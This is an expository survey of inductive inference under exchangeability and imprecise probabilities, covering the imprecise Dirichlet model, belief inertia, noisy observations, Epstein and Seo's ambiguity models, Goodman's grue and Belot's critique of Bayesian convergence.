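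Most users set s to 1 or 2. One argument for s = 1 is that it reconciles Bayesian predictions with confidence limits, which statisticians calculate without a prior. A. R. Thatcher showed in 1964 that the lower and upper confidence limits for predicting yes/no outcomes match Bayesian limits from two priors. These are the two extreme priors of the IDM with s = 1. Setting s = 2 also covers Ada's uniform prior, and Bernard favours it for some problems with many categories, such as estimating an average. For the six marbles, s = 1 gives red an interval of 0.143 to 0.286, compared with 0.125 to 0.375 for s = 2.

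Neither value covers every prior that a sensible person might hold. A uniform prior over eleven colours is equivalent to eleven imaginary observations, and an IDM with s large enough to include it would give red an interval of 0.059 to 0.706. The IDM with s = 2 gives a narrower interval partly because it excludes priors as strong as Ben's, which has a strength of ten. After 700 heads in 1,000 tosses, its interval is 0.699 to 0.701, while Ben's forecast is 0.695.

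General principles might settle how fast imprecise beliefs narrow. In *Coherent Predictive Inference under Exchangeability with Imprecise Probabilities*, De Cooman, De Bock and Diniz (2015) start from two. The first is that predictions must not depend on how the learner names or groups the categories. The second, which they call specificity, is that a learner who asks only about certain categories can discard the observations that fell outside them. For example, someone who wants to know whether the next marble that isn't blue will be red can ignore the blue draws.

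These principles do not determine how fast a learner should learn, or even whether she should. A system based on Haldane's prior satisfies both, and its predictions go from completely imprecise to completely precise after one observation. Another system also satisfies both, but it gives an outcome a lower probability of n/(n + s) if the outcome has occurred in all n trials, and zero if it has ever failed to occur. After one red marble in six draws, its interval for red is 0 to 1, and no further draws can narrow it. This example disproved a conjecture that the IDM was the most cautious of the systems that satisfy both principles and give the same probability of a repeat after one trial.

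De Cooman and colleagues add a third condition, on surprise, to single out the IDM's predictions for the next observation. They measure surprise at an event by the lower probability that it does not happen, and require each additional past occurrence to reduce the surprise by at least as much as the one before. In the IDM, every occurrence reduces it by the same amount. Among systems that meet all three conditions, the IDM gives the most cautious predictions for the next observation. The third condition is harder to accept than the other two, because someone could reasonably hold that the first red marble should reduce her surprise at red more than the fiftieth does.

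Even then, the learner has to choose s herself. She can do so by stating the lowest probability she would give, after a single draw, to the next marble having the same colour. This probability equals 1/(1 + s), so 1/2 gives s = 1 and 1/3 gives s = 2. According to the same work, a larger s gives wider intervals for predictions of the next observation but, contrary to a common belief, not for every question. The proposed remedy is to also include all Dirichlet priors with strengths below s, which leaves the predictions for the next observation unchanged.

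### Sets of priors that never narrow

Before any draws, the IDM is completely uninformative about the colour of the next marble but still implies some definite beliefs, a state Walley calls near-ignorance. With s = 2, it gives a probability of at least 2/3 to the first two marbles being both red or both not red. Exchangeability alone guarantees only 1/2, since two tosses of a coin with bias θ differ with probability 2θ(1 − θ), which is at most 1/2. The IDM can learn because it includes an assumption about how strongly one draw bears on the next.

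Observations may not narrow a learner's beliefs at all if her credal set puts no limit on the strength of its priors. Suppose the set contains every beta prior, and she sees 500 heads in 1,000 tosses. One of these priors is equivalent to having already seen 9,000 tosses, 8,500 of them heads, so it now gives heads a probability of (8,500 + 500)/(9,000 + 1,000), or 0.9. Other priors in the set give 0.1, 0.99 or any other value strictly between 0 and 1, so her interval for the next toss is as wide as it was before the first.

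Each of these priors would eventually lead to the right forecast, but no amount of data is enough to bring all of them close to it at once. This problem is called belief inertia. For example, if half the tosses land heads, the prior that forecasts 0.9 after 1,000 tosses forecasts about 0.504 after a million. But another prior in the set, equivalent to billions of imaginary tosses, forecasts 0.9 after a million. The set of all priors for the bias also has belief inertia, since it includes the beta priors.

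A set that contains every probability function, exchangeable or not, includes anti-inductive ones, under which each head makes another head less likely. One reverses Laplace's rule and gives heads a probability of (tails + 1)/(tosses + 2). After 700 heads in 1,000 tosses, the probability it gives heads is 0.300. Exchangeability over an infinite sequence rules out this function but not the beta priors with billions of imaginary tosses, so judging order irrelevant cannot prevent belief inertia.

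Joyce considered, but did not endorse, two restrictions on the set of priors. Every prior would have to give some weight to every interval of biases, and every starting forecast would have to lie within limits such as 0.1 and 0.9. Vallinder proves that the range of forecasts still would not narrow, because whatever the data, every value between the limits is the forecast of some permitted prior. For instance, a prior equivalent to 100,000 imaginary tosses with 89,390 heads starts with a forecast of 0.894, and after 500 heads in 1,000 actual tosses its forecast is 0.89.

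For learning to be possible, the set needs a limit on the total number of imaginary tosses in each prior. If no prior counts for more than S of them, the interval after N real tosses is at most S/(N + S) wide. The IDM has such a limit because it fixes s. Vallinder suggests instead allowing only beta priors whose imaginary heads and tails stay within some fixed ratio m of each other, but this repair also fails. With m = 9, it only requires starting forecasts between 0.1 and 0.9, so the prior in the last example is still in the set and Vallinder's theorem applies.

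### Is belief inertia general?

Joyce accepts inertia in the case of the coin. He argues that someone who knows nothing about a coin's bias also knows nothing about how tosses should change her opinion of it. Vallinder replies that the same reasoning would stop us from learning about almost anything.

The argument starts from Joyce's reason for using credal sets, which is that a precise credence is often more specific than the evidence supports. On this view, a learner's set should contain every probability function compatible with her evidence. Before she has any evidence, very few functions are ruled out. Some constraints are plausible, such as that her credence in heads should be 0.7 if she learns that the chance of heads is 0.7. But these constraints determine only what she should believe on learning a chance or a physical symmetry, not how likely each chance or symmetry is. Her credence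 in any claim that could be true or false therefore starts out ranging from 0 to 1.

She can narrow this range if she learns the relevant chance, but she rarely observes chances directly. To infer from a coin's shape that it is fair, she must already be confident that its size and the time of day don't matter. That confidence depends on physical theories, and her beliefs about those are also completely imprecise. She could defer to an expert, but she would first need some reason to think the person is one. Vallinder concludes that her credence in a claim will stay maximally imprecise unless her evidence logically entails the claim or its negation. She can still make a few comparisons, such as judging four heads in a row more likely than five.

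The conclusion depends on requiring the set to contain every credence function compatible with the evidence. If a learner may choose a smaller set, she can learn, but her choice then goes beyond her evidence, and Joyce objected to precise priors for the same reason. Vallinder thinks defenders of imprecise credences may have to accept this and say only that going a little beyond the evidence is better than going far beyond it.

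Another reply places the requirement on the set as a whole. The philosopher Sarah Moss has defended constraints of this kind as a solution to belief inertia. They are attractive in the coin example because no single beta prior is obviously wrong. Enough tosses will bring the estimate from any one of them close to the observed frequency, and the trouble arises only when a set includes them all. We could require a rational set to narrow as evidence accumulates without ruling out any particular prior. But this requirement does not specify how quickly the set should narrow. Sets with strength limits of 2 and 2,000 both satisfy it, and after 1,000 tosses their intervals can be 0.002 and 0.667 wide.

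Another approach is to change the updating rule. Vallinder discusses a threshold rule, mentioned by Seamus Bradley and Katie Steele, that drops any prior in the set that gave the evidence too low a probability. With a fixed threshold, the result depends on whether the learner updates on the evidence all at once or in pieces. Suppose the threshold is 0.001 and she sees five heads and five tails. No prior for a coin's bias gives that exact sequence a probability above 1/1,024, so if she updates on all ten tosses together, she must drop every prior. If she updates on one toss at a time, Ada's prior survives, but so does one that gives heads a probability near 0.9 on every toss, whatever came before, because it gives each tail a probability of about 0.1, which is well above the threshold.

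A relative threshold works better. Suppose the learner starts with every prior for the coin's bias and drops those that gave the whole record less than a tenth of the probability the best one gave it. After 500 heads in 1,000 tosses, the remaining forecasts all lie between 0.466 and 0.534, and this range shrinks like 1/√N. The method relies on exchangeability, because if the set contained every probability function, some members would have given the whole record probability 1 while disagreeing completely about the next toss, and none of them would be dropped. Vallinder objects that threshold rules discard functions still compatible with the evidence. One can answer that very poor predictions are a good reason to discard a prior, but the learner still has to choose the threshold of one tenth.

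Another approach, which Vallinder describes and credits to the philosopher Richard Bradley, is to leave the set unchanged and rank the judgements it contains. After 500 heads in 1,000 tosses, the learner may be more confident that the probability of heads lies between 0.48 and 0.52 than that it lies above 0.6. This ranking captures what she has learned. But to bet on the next toss, she has to decide how much confidence is enough to ignore the rest of the range, and that decision, like the choice of s, determines how quickly the range she uses narrows.

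### When observations can be mistaken

The IDM limits the strength of its priors but includes priors with tⱼ arbitrarily close to zero. These priors cause no problems when observations are perfect. For example, suppose a learner's prior probability for red is one in a billion and s = 2. If the first marble she draws is red, her forecast for red rises to about 1/3.

The interval may not narrow at all if she might have misread the colour. Piatti, Zaffalon and Trojani (2005), in *Limits of Learning from Imperfect Observations under Prior Ignorance*, add a fixed probability of error to each observation. They prove that if any outcome can be mistaken for any other, however rarely, the IDM's interval for the probability of the next true outcome stays at 0 to 1 at any sample size.

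In this example, a medical test gives the wrong result 1% of the time for both healthy and ill patients. The table shows the probability that the next patient is ill under three of the IDM's priors with s = 2.

| Prior probability of illness | Two positives, perfect test | Two positives, 1% errors | Five positives, 1% errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.750 | 0.747 | 0.856 |
| 0.0001 | 0.500 | 0.124 | 0.711 |
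| 0.000001 | 0.500 | 0.002 | 0.710 |

With the first prior, allowing for errors makes almost no difference. With the last, the learner is so sure that nearly everyone is healthy that she considers two false positives more likely than two ill patients. Five positives change her mind, but someone whose prior probability was one in a trillion would still have a forecast below 0.001. For any number of positive results, the IDM contains a prior so extreme that under it they are probably all errors, so the lower probability of illness stays at zero. For the same reason, the upper probability stays at 1 after any number of negative results.

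*Limits of Learning about a Categorical Latent Variable under Prior Near-Ignorance* (Piatti, Zaffalon and colleagues, 2009) proves that the problem affects every near-ignorance set of priors, not only the IDM. If the probability of the data varies continuously with the unknown chances and is never zero, a learner who starts completely uninformed about a quantity stays completely uninformed about it. The IDM can learn from perfect observations because observing even one ill patient has zero probability if the chance of illness is zero. Blurred measurements also remove this zero. If a continuous reading such as a blood level can take any value in both healthy and ill patients, no reading rules anything out.

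The IDM's interval still doesn't narrow if the error rate is uncertain or varies from one observation to the next, or if we predict test results instead of illness. With a 1% error rate, the probability of a positive result must lie between 0.01 and 0.99, and the IDM's interval for the next result stays at exactly that range.

Applying the ordinary IDM to test results and correcting for errors afterwards can produce impossible probabilities. If ten tests with a 20% error rate all come back negative, the ordinary IDM gives a positive result on the next test an upper probability of 2/12, or about 0.167. This is lower than the 0.2 that errors alone would produce, so the correction gives illness an upper probability of about −0.06.

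An error-free signal would restore some learning. If healthy patients never test positive, one positive result raises the lower probability of illness above zero, even if the test misses some people who are ill. Otherwise, the learner has to exclude the most extreme priors. In preliminary experiments, Piatti and colleagues found that learning resumed as soon as they did this. The table suggests that a very small exclusion can be enough. If the learner drops only priors that make illness or health less probable than one in a million, five positive results bring her lower probability of illness to 0.710, compared with 0.714 for a perfect test.

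This may help to explain why people who use the IDM in practice get sensible results, a question Piatti and colleagues leave open. These users usually treat their data as free of error, and when errors are rare, their answers can be close to those they would get by allowing for errors and excluding the extreme priors. But the learner still has to justify excluding those priors. Someone who rules out probabilities below one in a million is no longer completely uninformed about the next patient, and no one has yet proposed a principle that justifies that cutoff.

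## What if the cases look alike but may not be identical?

A learner may know of no difference between cases and still doubt that they are the same. In a 1991 book, Walley called this lack of any known difference "symmetry of evidence". He distinguished it from "evidence of symmetry", which is a positive reason to think the cases are alike, such as having watched one machine stamp all the coins.

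The distinction matters even for a single toss, as de Cooman and Miranda show in *Symmetry of Models Versus Models of Symmetry* (2008). Suppose you know nothing about a coin, which might be fair, heavily loaded or two-headed. Swapping the labels "heads" and "tails" should leave your beliefs unchanged, and the only single probability with that property is 0.5. But 0.5 is also the right credence if you know that the coin is perfectly symmetrical. A precise Bayesian therefore has to treat a bet on heads and the opposite bet on tails as equally good in both situations. De Cooman and Miranda think you should be indifferent between the bets when the coin is symmetrical, but they argue that you are undecided when the coin is unknown. If you were indifferent, adding a penny to one of the bets would make you prefer it, but this wouldn't happen if you were undecided. A credal set can represent the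 difference.

The same distinction applies to the order of tosses. The learner in the previous section who didn't know which order was more likely had two priors. Swapping the tosses turned each prior into the other, so the set was symmetric, but neither prior was exchangeable.

### One coin, many hands

The economists Epstein and Seo (2010), in *Symmetry of evidence without evidence of symmetry*, imagine a coin that a different person tosses each time. The learner thinks each result depends on both the coin's bias and the person's technique. She understands technique poorly, but has no reason to distinguish one person from another or to think their techniques are related.

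Suppose she can have a ticket that pays £1 if the first two tosses land heads then tails, or one that pays £1 if they land tails then heads. Her evidence is symmetric, so she values them equally. She can also have a mixed ticket, which becomes one of these two depending on a fair coin flipped after both tosses. In expected-utility theory, a person has a single probability function and ranks bets by their average payoff. The mixed ticket must then be worth exactly as much as each of the others, because its chance of winning is the average of two equal chances.

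Epstein and Seo think that someone worried about technique could reasonably prefer the mixed ticket. Suppose the learner believes the chance of heads on each toss could be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6, and she judges a ticket by its worst case. The worst case for heads-tails is that the first person favours tails and the second favours heads, so its chance of winning is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. The worst case for tails-heads is the reverse, and its chance is also 0.16. But techniques that hurt one ticket help the other, so the mixed ticket does worst when both people favour the same side, and its chance is then still 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. She would pay up to 24p for it and only 16p for either of the others.

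No single probability function that treats the two original tickets alike can produce this preference. Under expected utility, symmetric evidence leads to an exchangeable prior, and de Finetti's theorem then gives every toss the same unknown bias. Epstein and Seo conclude that exchangeability combined with expected utility implies complete confidence that the experiments are identical, even though textbooks present exchangeability as a weak assumption.

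### Two extensions of de Finetti's theorem

Epstein and Seo replace expected utility with a rule that Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed in 1989. Under this rule, a person has a set of priors, works out a bet's expected payoff under each one, and values the bet at the lowest result. The set of priors represents ambiguity, which is economists' term for uncertainty that no single probability captures.

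One of their theorems assumes that mixing a bet with a reordered copy of itself never changes its value. They prove that this holds exactly when every prior in the set is exchangeable, so that the set has the form

𝒫 = { ∫ ℓ^∞ dμ(ℓ) : μ ∈ M }.

Here ℓ is a probability law for a single toss, ℓ^∞ is the law of independent tosses that all follow ℓ, and M is a set of priors μ over such laws. For a coin, ℓ is given by the bias θ, and the IDM is one such set of priors. The learner may be very unsure of the bias, but she is certain that it is the same on every toss.

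She can still want to hedge against uncertainty about the coin's bias. Suppose the probability of heads is either 0.3 or 0.7. A bet on heads on the first toss and a bet on tails on the second each have a worst-case chance of winning of 0.3, but an even mixture of the two wins with probability 0.5 whichever bias is right. However, she never values a mixture of a bet on heads then tails and a bet on tails then heads more than either bet alone.

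The other theorem allows her to. It keeps the symmetry requirement and adds an axiom that says, roughly, that the poorly understood influences on different tosses are unrelated. This excludes a learner who is sure that exactly one of the tossers is a cheat who favours heads. She would gain by mixing bets on tails from two different people, since they cannot both be the cheat. A further axiom strengthens the usual preference for hedging, and Epstein and Seo leave open whether it follows from the others. Together, the axioms hold exactly when the value of a bet f is

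U(f) = ∫ V(f) dμ(V),

where each V is the worst-case valuation of someone who regards the tosses as indistinguishable and unrelated, and μ is a single probability measure over these valuations. In the simplest version for a coin, each V corresponds to an interval I of chances of heads, and the formula becomes

U(f) = ∫ [ min over θ₁, θ₂, … in I of E(f | θ₁, θ₂, …) ] dμ(I).

Each toss has its own chance θᵢ, which can lie anywhere in the interval I. The same interval applies to every toss, so the tosses are indistinguishable, but they need not be identical. The unknown parameter is an interval of chances instead of a single chance. If the learner is certain that the interval has zero width, the formula reduces to de Finetti's.

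Because μ is a single measure, this version allows no ambiguity about which interval is correct. *De Finetti Meets Ellsberg* (Epstein and Seo, 2013) replaces μ with a set of measures, so a learner can face ambiguity about both the factor common to all cases and the one that varies between them.

### Learning an interval

Suppose the learner thinks the coin's chance of heads depends on who tosses it, but that the coin either favours tails, with a chance of heads between 0.25 and 0.45, or favours heads, with a chance between 0.55 and 0.75. She finds the two intervals equally credible. Her lower probability of heads on the next toss is the average of the two lower ends, 0.40, and her upper probability is the average of the two upper ends, 0.60.

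In Epstein and Seo's model, she updates her credence in each interval by Bayes' rule, using a likelihood L(data | I). They mostly study a version in which L is the average probability of the data over the biases in I. If she weights these biases equally, she is more than 99% sure of the upper interval after seeing 60 heads in 100 tosses. Her range for the probability of heads on the next toss then moves to about 0.55 to 0.75, but it is still 0.20 wide.

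Epstein and Seo prove that, with finitely many non-overlapping intervals, the learner's credence in an interval tends to 1 on almost every sequence that interval's likelihood could generate. Even if 60% of tosses keep landing heads, she never narrows her range to 0.60, because she does not treat earlier people's techniques as evidence about the next person's.

Her imprecision vanishes if the tosses really are i.i.d. and she gave their exact chance some credence at the start, alongside a wider interval. She then becomes certain of that chance.

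Overlapping intervals can leave her somewhere in between. Suppose the candidates are 0.45 to 0.55 and 0.30 to 0.70, she initially finds them equally credible, and the frequency of heads settles inside the narrower one. Both intervals are compatible with that frequency, but the narrower one spreads its weight over a range a quarter as wide, which makes the frequency four times as likely. Her credence in the narrower interval therefore tends to 0.8, and her imprecision falls from 0.25 and levels off at 0.16.

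The likelihood in these examples is hard to reconcile with the worry that motivated the model. The learner interprets past tosses as if they all shared one bias somewhere in the interval, but when she forecasts, she allows each toss to have its own bias. The axioms permit this because they place almost no restrictions on the likelihood.

### An urn that somebody refills

Epstein and Schneider (2007), in *Learning Under Ambiguity*, compare two urns, each holding five balls that are black or white. In each urn, a fair coin toss determined the colour of one ball, the "coin ball". The learner knows only that the other four include at least one of each colour, so between one and three of them are black. Each period she draws a ball and puts it back. The first urn never changes. In the second, the coin ball stays, but each period a new administrator, who knows nothing of earlier urns or draws,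 replaces the other four balls under the same restriction.

Before any draws, the two urns look the same. If m of the other four balls are black, the chance of drawing black is (m + 0.5)/5, which ranges from 0.3 to 0.7. The table shows how the range for the next draw changes in Epstein and Schneider's model if the learner still considers every composition possible after the first draw.

| Probability that the next ball is black | Before any draw | After one black ball | After very many draws, 60% of them black |
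|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanging urn | 0.300 to 0.700 | 0.333 to 0.714 | 0.600 |
| Refilled urn | 0.300 to 0.700 | 0.314 to 0.733 | 0.400 to 0.800 |

One black ball narrows the range slightly for the unchanging urn and widens it slightly for the refilled one. In the long run, the learner discovers the make-up of the unchanging urn, but for the refilled urn she discovers only that the coin ball is black. The next administrator may still put in one, two or three black balls, so the chance of drawing black is anything from 2/5 to 4/5.

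To learn the colour of the coin ball, she has to compare different accounts of the urns she has already drawn from. A white coin ball could also produce 60% black draws, if every administrator had put in three black balls. In Epstein and Schneider's model, she drops the less plausible accounts using a relative threshold like the one in the previous section. After 60 black balls in 100 draws, the record is about 315 times as probable under the best account with a black coin ball as under the best account with a white one. This ratio keeps growing with further draws if the frequency stays at 60%.

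The model separates what the learner tries to learn from what she does not. Her probabilities for the next observation are

{ ∫ ℓ(· | θ) dμₜ(θ) : μₜ ∈ Mₜ, ℓ ∈ 𝓛 },

where θ is the fixed feature (here, the colour of the coin ball), Mₜ is her set of posteriors for it, and 𝓛 is a set of likelihoods, one for each view of how the varying factors might behave next time. Epstein and Schneider prove that, under certain conditions, Mₜ shrinks to certainty about one value of θ if the observed frequencies converge. But 𝓛 stays the same however much she observes, so ambiguity about the next draw need not vanish.

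Their own application is to an investor who is learning the average return on shares. Her range for the average monthly return extends on each side of the sample mean by

λ̄ + bσ/√t,

where σ is the monthly standard deviation of returns, t is the number of months observed, b depends on her threshold, and λ̄ allows for influences she does not expect to understand. With the values they use for American shares (σ of about 5.5%, b of 1.96 and λ̄ of 0.1%), the range for the annual return is about 26 percentage points wide after ten years and 11 after 79 years. It never falls below 2.4. The investor does not learn this minimum from the data, because she chose λ̄ at the start.

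### The precise Bayesian's reply

A Bayesian can object that the learner has given up too early and should also assign probabilities to the ways an administrator might fill the urn. Suppose each administrator independently chooses one, two or three black balls with equal probability. The average is two, so the chance of black is 0.6 if the coin ball is black and 0.4 if it is white. The draws are then like tosses of a coin with one of two biases, and if 60% are black, her forecast tends to 0.6. She doesn't need to know the administrators' habits. If she treats the administrators as independent draws from one population, and her prior covers the possible habits, her forecast will approach the observed frequency.

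This reply also shows that Epstein and Seo's word "identical" can mislead. The urns in the Bayesian's model differ from draw to draw, yet the draws are exchangeable. Exchangeability commits her to treating the urns as a sample from a single population, so that their differences average out.

An exchangeable Bayesian is still certain from the start that the frequency of black balls will converge, but nothing in the story of the administrators guarantees it. They might put in one black ball for ten draws, three for the next hundred, one for the next thousand, and so on. With a black coin ball, the frequency would then swing between about 0.44 and 0.76 forever. A stable record can't rule out continuing variation either. Epstein and Schneider point out that many processes whose law differs from one period to the next can't be distinguished from an i.i.d. process with any finite sample.

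The dispute is about whether the learner has any basis for a probability over techniques. The preference for the mixed ticket does not settle it, since a precise Bayesian sees no reason to judge a ticket by its worst case. A learner who has watched many people toss coins of known bias does have a basis, and keeping the full interval would ignore what she knows. But if she only lacks reasons to tell the tossers apart, she has added the assumption that they come from a single population.

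Epstein and Seo's later paper allows a compromise. In one example, airlines are deciding which routes to enter, and a policy maker knows the possible equilibria but not how the airlines will settle on one. She can assign precise probabilities to the equilibria, which gives de Finetti's model, or she can give those probabilities a weight of 1 − a and assign the remaining weight, a, to complete ignorance. For the refilled urn with a black coin ball, a forecast of 0.6 and a = 0.25 give a range of 0.55 to 0.65. The learner chooses a, as she does s in the IDM, but unlike the effect of s, the effect of a does not fade as observations accumulate.

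### Before and after the first toss

Epstein and Seo proved a theorem in *Symmetry or Dynamic Consistency?* (2010) that gives precise Bayesians another argument. For example, the learner values the mixed ticket at 24p before any toss. If the first toss lands heads, the ticket wins only if the second lands tails and the fair coin picks heads-tails, so its worst-case chance is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20. The worst case is also 0.20 if the first toss lands tails. She therefore prefers the ticket to a sure 22p beforehand, but she knows that she will prefer the 22p however the first toss lands.

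This violates dynamic consistency, which requires that if she would prefer one bet to another after every possible result, she already prefers it now. The theorem combines dynamic consistency with symmetry (indifference to the order of the tosses) and consequentialism (ignoring what a bet would have paid had past tosses landed differently). Together with mild technical conditions, these three requirements make her preferences additive across outcomes. In the standard models of ambiguity, additivity rules out ambiguity, so her preferences follow expected utility.

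Epstein and Seo acknowledge that one could read the theorem as a case against ambiguity. They prefer to relax one of the requirements because they think a careful person with little understanding of tossing technique should not have to behave as if she were confident. Their model of intervals keeps dynamic consistency only when each toss is either evidence or something to bet on, but the first toss of the mixed ticket is both.

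Another option is to give up symmetry, which has some appeal when the tosses are far apart in time. Chen and Epstein (2020), in *A Central Limit Theorem for Sets of Probability Measures*, use a set that lets the chance on each toss depend on earlier results, as long as it stays within the interval. The mixed ticket is then worth 20p from the beginning, and the inconsistency disappears. But the order of the tosses now matters. In one member of this set, the first toss has a 0.6 probability of heads, and the second has a probability of 0.6 after heads and 0.4 after tails. Someone who used that member and saw only that the second toss landed heads would give the first a 0.69 probability of heads, which is outside the interval of 0.4 to 0.6.

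A precise exchangeable prior satisfies all the requirements at once, which is an advantage for anyone who must make a sequence of related bets. Someone who observes first and bets later can use intervals without facing the conflict.

### Countries as coin tosses

Epstein and Seo's main example of such a person is a policy maker who studies economic growth in other countries before choosing a policy for her own. A typical regression explains the growth rate of country i by

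sᵢ = β·xᵢ + εᵢ,

where xᵢ lists measured features such as investment and schooling, β gives their effects, and εᵢ is whatever remains. Standard methods assume that once the regression has allowed for the measured features, the same probability law governs every country's residual εᵢ. The economists William Brock and Steven Durlauf criticised this assumption in 2001. Theories of growth are so open-ended, they argued, that no list of features can account for every way in which countries might differ.

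Epstein and Seo attribute the problem to the single probability function, not to the symmetry. An analyst who has already included every difference she can name has no reason to treat one residual differently from another, but she may still suspect that the countries differ in ways she has missed. If she uses an interval for the residuals, she can learn β from the other countries and keep some imprecision about her own. How much she keeps depends on how different she thinks the countries might be, and she cannot learn this from the regression if she has no theory of the differences.

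## What could justify or test the judgement that order does not matter?

The rules of probability do not require anyone to judge a sequence exchangeable. A learner who makes this judgement can expect to learn from frequencies, but she may have no good reason for it, and observations may show it was wrong.

### Hume's problem and de Finetti's answer

In the eighteenth century, the Scottish philosopher David Hume asked what entitles us to expect unobserved cases to resemble observed ones. Logic does not, because there is no contradiction in supposing that bread will stop nourishing us tomorrow. Experience does not either, because anyone who argues that such expectations will be right again since they were right before is relying on the inference that Hume questioned.

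De Finetti asked instead what would make a person expect the resemblance. If her probabilities are coherent (they obey the rules of probability) and exchangeable, she must let observed frequencies guide her forecasts unless she was certain of the bias from the start. She doesn't need a further principle that nature is uniform. Hintikka (1970), in *Unknown Probabilities, Bayesianism, and de Finetti's Representation Theorem*, quotes de Finetti's conclusion that rich enough experience always leads us to expect future frequencies close to those already observed.

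Sandy Zabell, a historian of probability, considers this a partial solution, because it works only for someone who already has exchangeable beliefs. He sets out the argument in his book of essays, *Symmetry and Its Discontents*, but also warns that the power of symmetry arguments is the source of "their potential treachery". Simon Huttegger quotes this warning in *Consistency and Symmetry* (2017), where he argues that in practice nobody can draw interesting inductive conclusions without some symmetry in their beliefs.

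In *Grades of Inductive Skepticism* (2014), Brian Skyrms thinks there is little to say about complete scepticism, but that more limited versions are worth analysing. De Finetti's theorem refutes one limited sceptic, who has exchangeable beliefs, is unsure of the bias and still denies that frequencies should affect her forecasts. Hume could accept this and still ask why anyone should have exchangeable beliefs.

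If we try to justify them by the principle of indifference, the result depends on what we count as the possibilities, as it did with the marbles of unknown colour. Under this principle, we treat possibilities as equally likely when we have no reason to favour any of them. If all sequences of ten tosses are equally likely, the learner learns nothing, whereas if all eleven possible numbers of heads are equally likely, she follows Laplace's rule. Both sets of beliefs are exchangeable. In *The Principle of Indifference and Inductive Skepticism*, Smithson argues against the philosopher Michael Huemer that the principle, if anything, supports the sceptic.

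### Green and grue

Exchangeability also depends on how we describe the outcomes. In the 1950s, the philosopher Nelson Goodman used the invented word "grue" to show that the same evidence can support opposite predictions under different descriptions. Suppose every gem in a long series is either green or blue. A gem is grue if it is among the first two and green, or comes later and is blue.

Ada applies Laplace's rule to the colours. The table shows every order in which two of the first three gems can be grue.

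| Described by "grue" | Described by colour | Ada's probability |
|---|---|---|
| grue, grue, not grue | green, green, green | 1/4 |
| grue, not grue, grue | green, blue, blue | 1/12 |
| not grue, grue, grue | blue, green, blue | 1/12 |

The rows of the first column are reorderings of each other, but Ada gives the first row a higher probability than the others. Her beliefs are exchangeable when she describes the gems by colour, but not when she describes them as grue or not grue. The opposite is true of Gus, who applies Laplace's rule to "grue".

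If the switch instead comes just after gem 100 and the first 100 gems are green, they are all grue as well. Ada gives a probability of 0.990 to the next gem being green, and Gus gives the same probability to its being blue. Both are coherent, and the record cannot favour either because they gave it exactly the same probability.

If green gems keep appearing, Gus will change his mind, though he needs to see another hundred before he considers green as likely as blue. But a sceptic can always define a new version of "grue" whose switch comes just after the latest observation.

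A learner also can't avoid the choice by treating both descriptions as exchangeable. In an endless exchangeable sequence, one green gem can't make another less likely to be green. If "grue" is exchangeable too, an early green gem can't make a late one more likely to be green. Seeing early gems therefore can't change her beliefs about late ones, and the only beliefs that satisfy both conditions give every gem an independent 0.5 chance of being green.

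Most of us would side with Ada. But the theorem applies equally to both descriptions, so our reason for preferring "green" has to come from elsewhere, such as our beliefs about what makes gems green. De Finetti could accept this, since he thought exchangeability described a person's opinion.

### Should rational beliefs be symmetric?

In *De Finetti's theorem without symmetries?*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz doubts that a rational person's opinions would have this symmetry even for coins. He considers twenty tosses that alternate perfectly, starting with heads, and thinks the next toss is more likely to be heads because the sequence might well continue to alternate. An irregular sequence that also has ten heads and ten tails would give no such reason to expect heads. An exchangeable learner must make the same forecast in both cases, and Ada's is 0.5.

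A tiny credence in the pattern is enough to produce Schwarz's verdict. Suppose a learner gives one chance in a million to the hypothesis that the tosses will alternate forever, starting with heads, and otherwise agrees with Ada. Ada's probability for the twenty alternating tosses is about one in 3.9 million, whereas their probability under the pattern is 1. After seeing them, the learner's credence in the pattern rises to about 0.80, and her probability of heads on the next toss is about 0.90.

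Schwarz extends the objection to weaker symmetries, such as Markov exchangeability and stationarity. Before seeing any data, a person may suspect a stable chance process, a deterministic pattern or a process in which each outcome depends on the last. He argues that rational credence should mix all these possibilities, and that such a mixture has no interesting symmetry.

He also suggests that if the learner sets aside a finite list of patterned sequences, her remaining beliefs may still be a mixture of i.i.d. processes. This is true of the learner in the example, who drops the pattern if the tosses stop alternating and then forecasts exactly as Ada does. She can therefore give up full exchangeability and still learn from frequencies.

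*De Finetti's Gambit* (Schwarz, 2025) defends symmetry differently, by appealing to the limits of memory. Fifty tosses have more than a quadrillion possible sequences, and nobody could store a separate probability for each. A learner with a beta prior stores only two numbers and adds 1 to one of them after each toss. Schwarz suggests that our brains do something similar. This would explain why people have roughly exchangeable beliefs, but it would not show that those beliefs are correct.

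### Certain to converge, but by whose lights?

As Glymour and Earman complained, a Bayesian's certainty that she will converge to the truth comes from her own prior. Belot (2013) argues in *Bayesian Orgulity* that Bayesian theory requires this kind of arrogance, with or without exchangeability.

Suppose a learner sees an endless series of zeros and ones, one digit at a time, and wants to know whether it is periodic, meaning that it repeats some block forever. No finite record can settle this. Belot calls her prior open-minded if, after any record, some further data would raise her credence in periodicity to at least one half and other data would lower it below one half. One such prior divides her credence between a fair coin and a list of all the periodic sequences.

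An adversary who chooses the digits in a series can keep an observer from ever settling on whether it is periodic. He repeats a block until she thinks the series is probably periodic, then adds irregular digits until she thinks it probably isn't. He then repeats the entire record so far until she changes her mind again, and keeps alternating in this way forever.

Sequences on which the learner never settles are common in one mathematical sense. Imagine two players who take turns adding a finite string of digits to the record. Whatever the first player adds, the second can reply with a string that moves the learner's credence above one half and back below it, so the second player can guarantee that the learner never settles. In topology, a set of sequences counts as typical if the second player can always force the sequence into it. Yet the standard rules of probability require every Bayesian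 learner to give probability zero to the set of sequences on which she fails. Belot objects that even a learner who knows how large this set is cannot admit any chance of being fooled in the long run.

His argument also applies to forecasts of the next outcome. Suppose it snows on exactly the days when a forecaster gives snow a probability below one half. Her forecasts will never match the frequencies, though she was certain they would. If each of Ada's tosses likewise lands heads exactly when she gives heads a probability below one half, the results alternate forever, starting with tails, like those of the alternating device at the start of the report.

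Huttegger replies in *Bayesian Convergence to the Truth and the Metaphysics of Possible Worlds* that no prior can be open-minded about every question, so being closed-minded about some is unavoidable and often reasonable. Huttegger also argues that topology is a theory of closeness rather than rational belief, so a topologically large set need not have positive probability. Most importantly, we only ever see finitely many observations. If a learner gives every finite record positive probability, then any record that begins a sequence on which she fails also begins one on which she succeeds, so she can never tell from her observations which kind of sequence she is facing.

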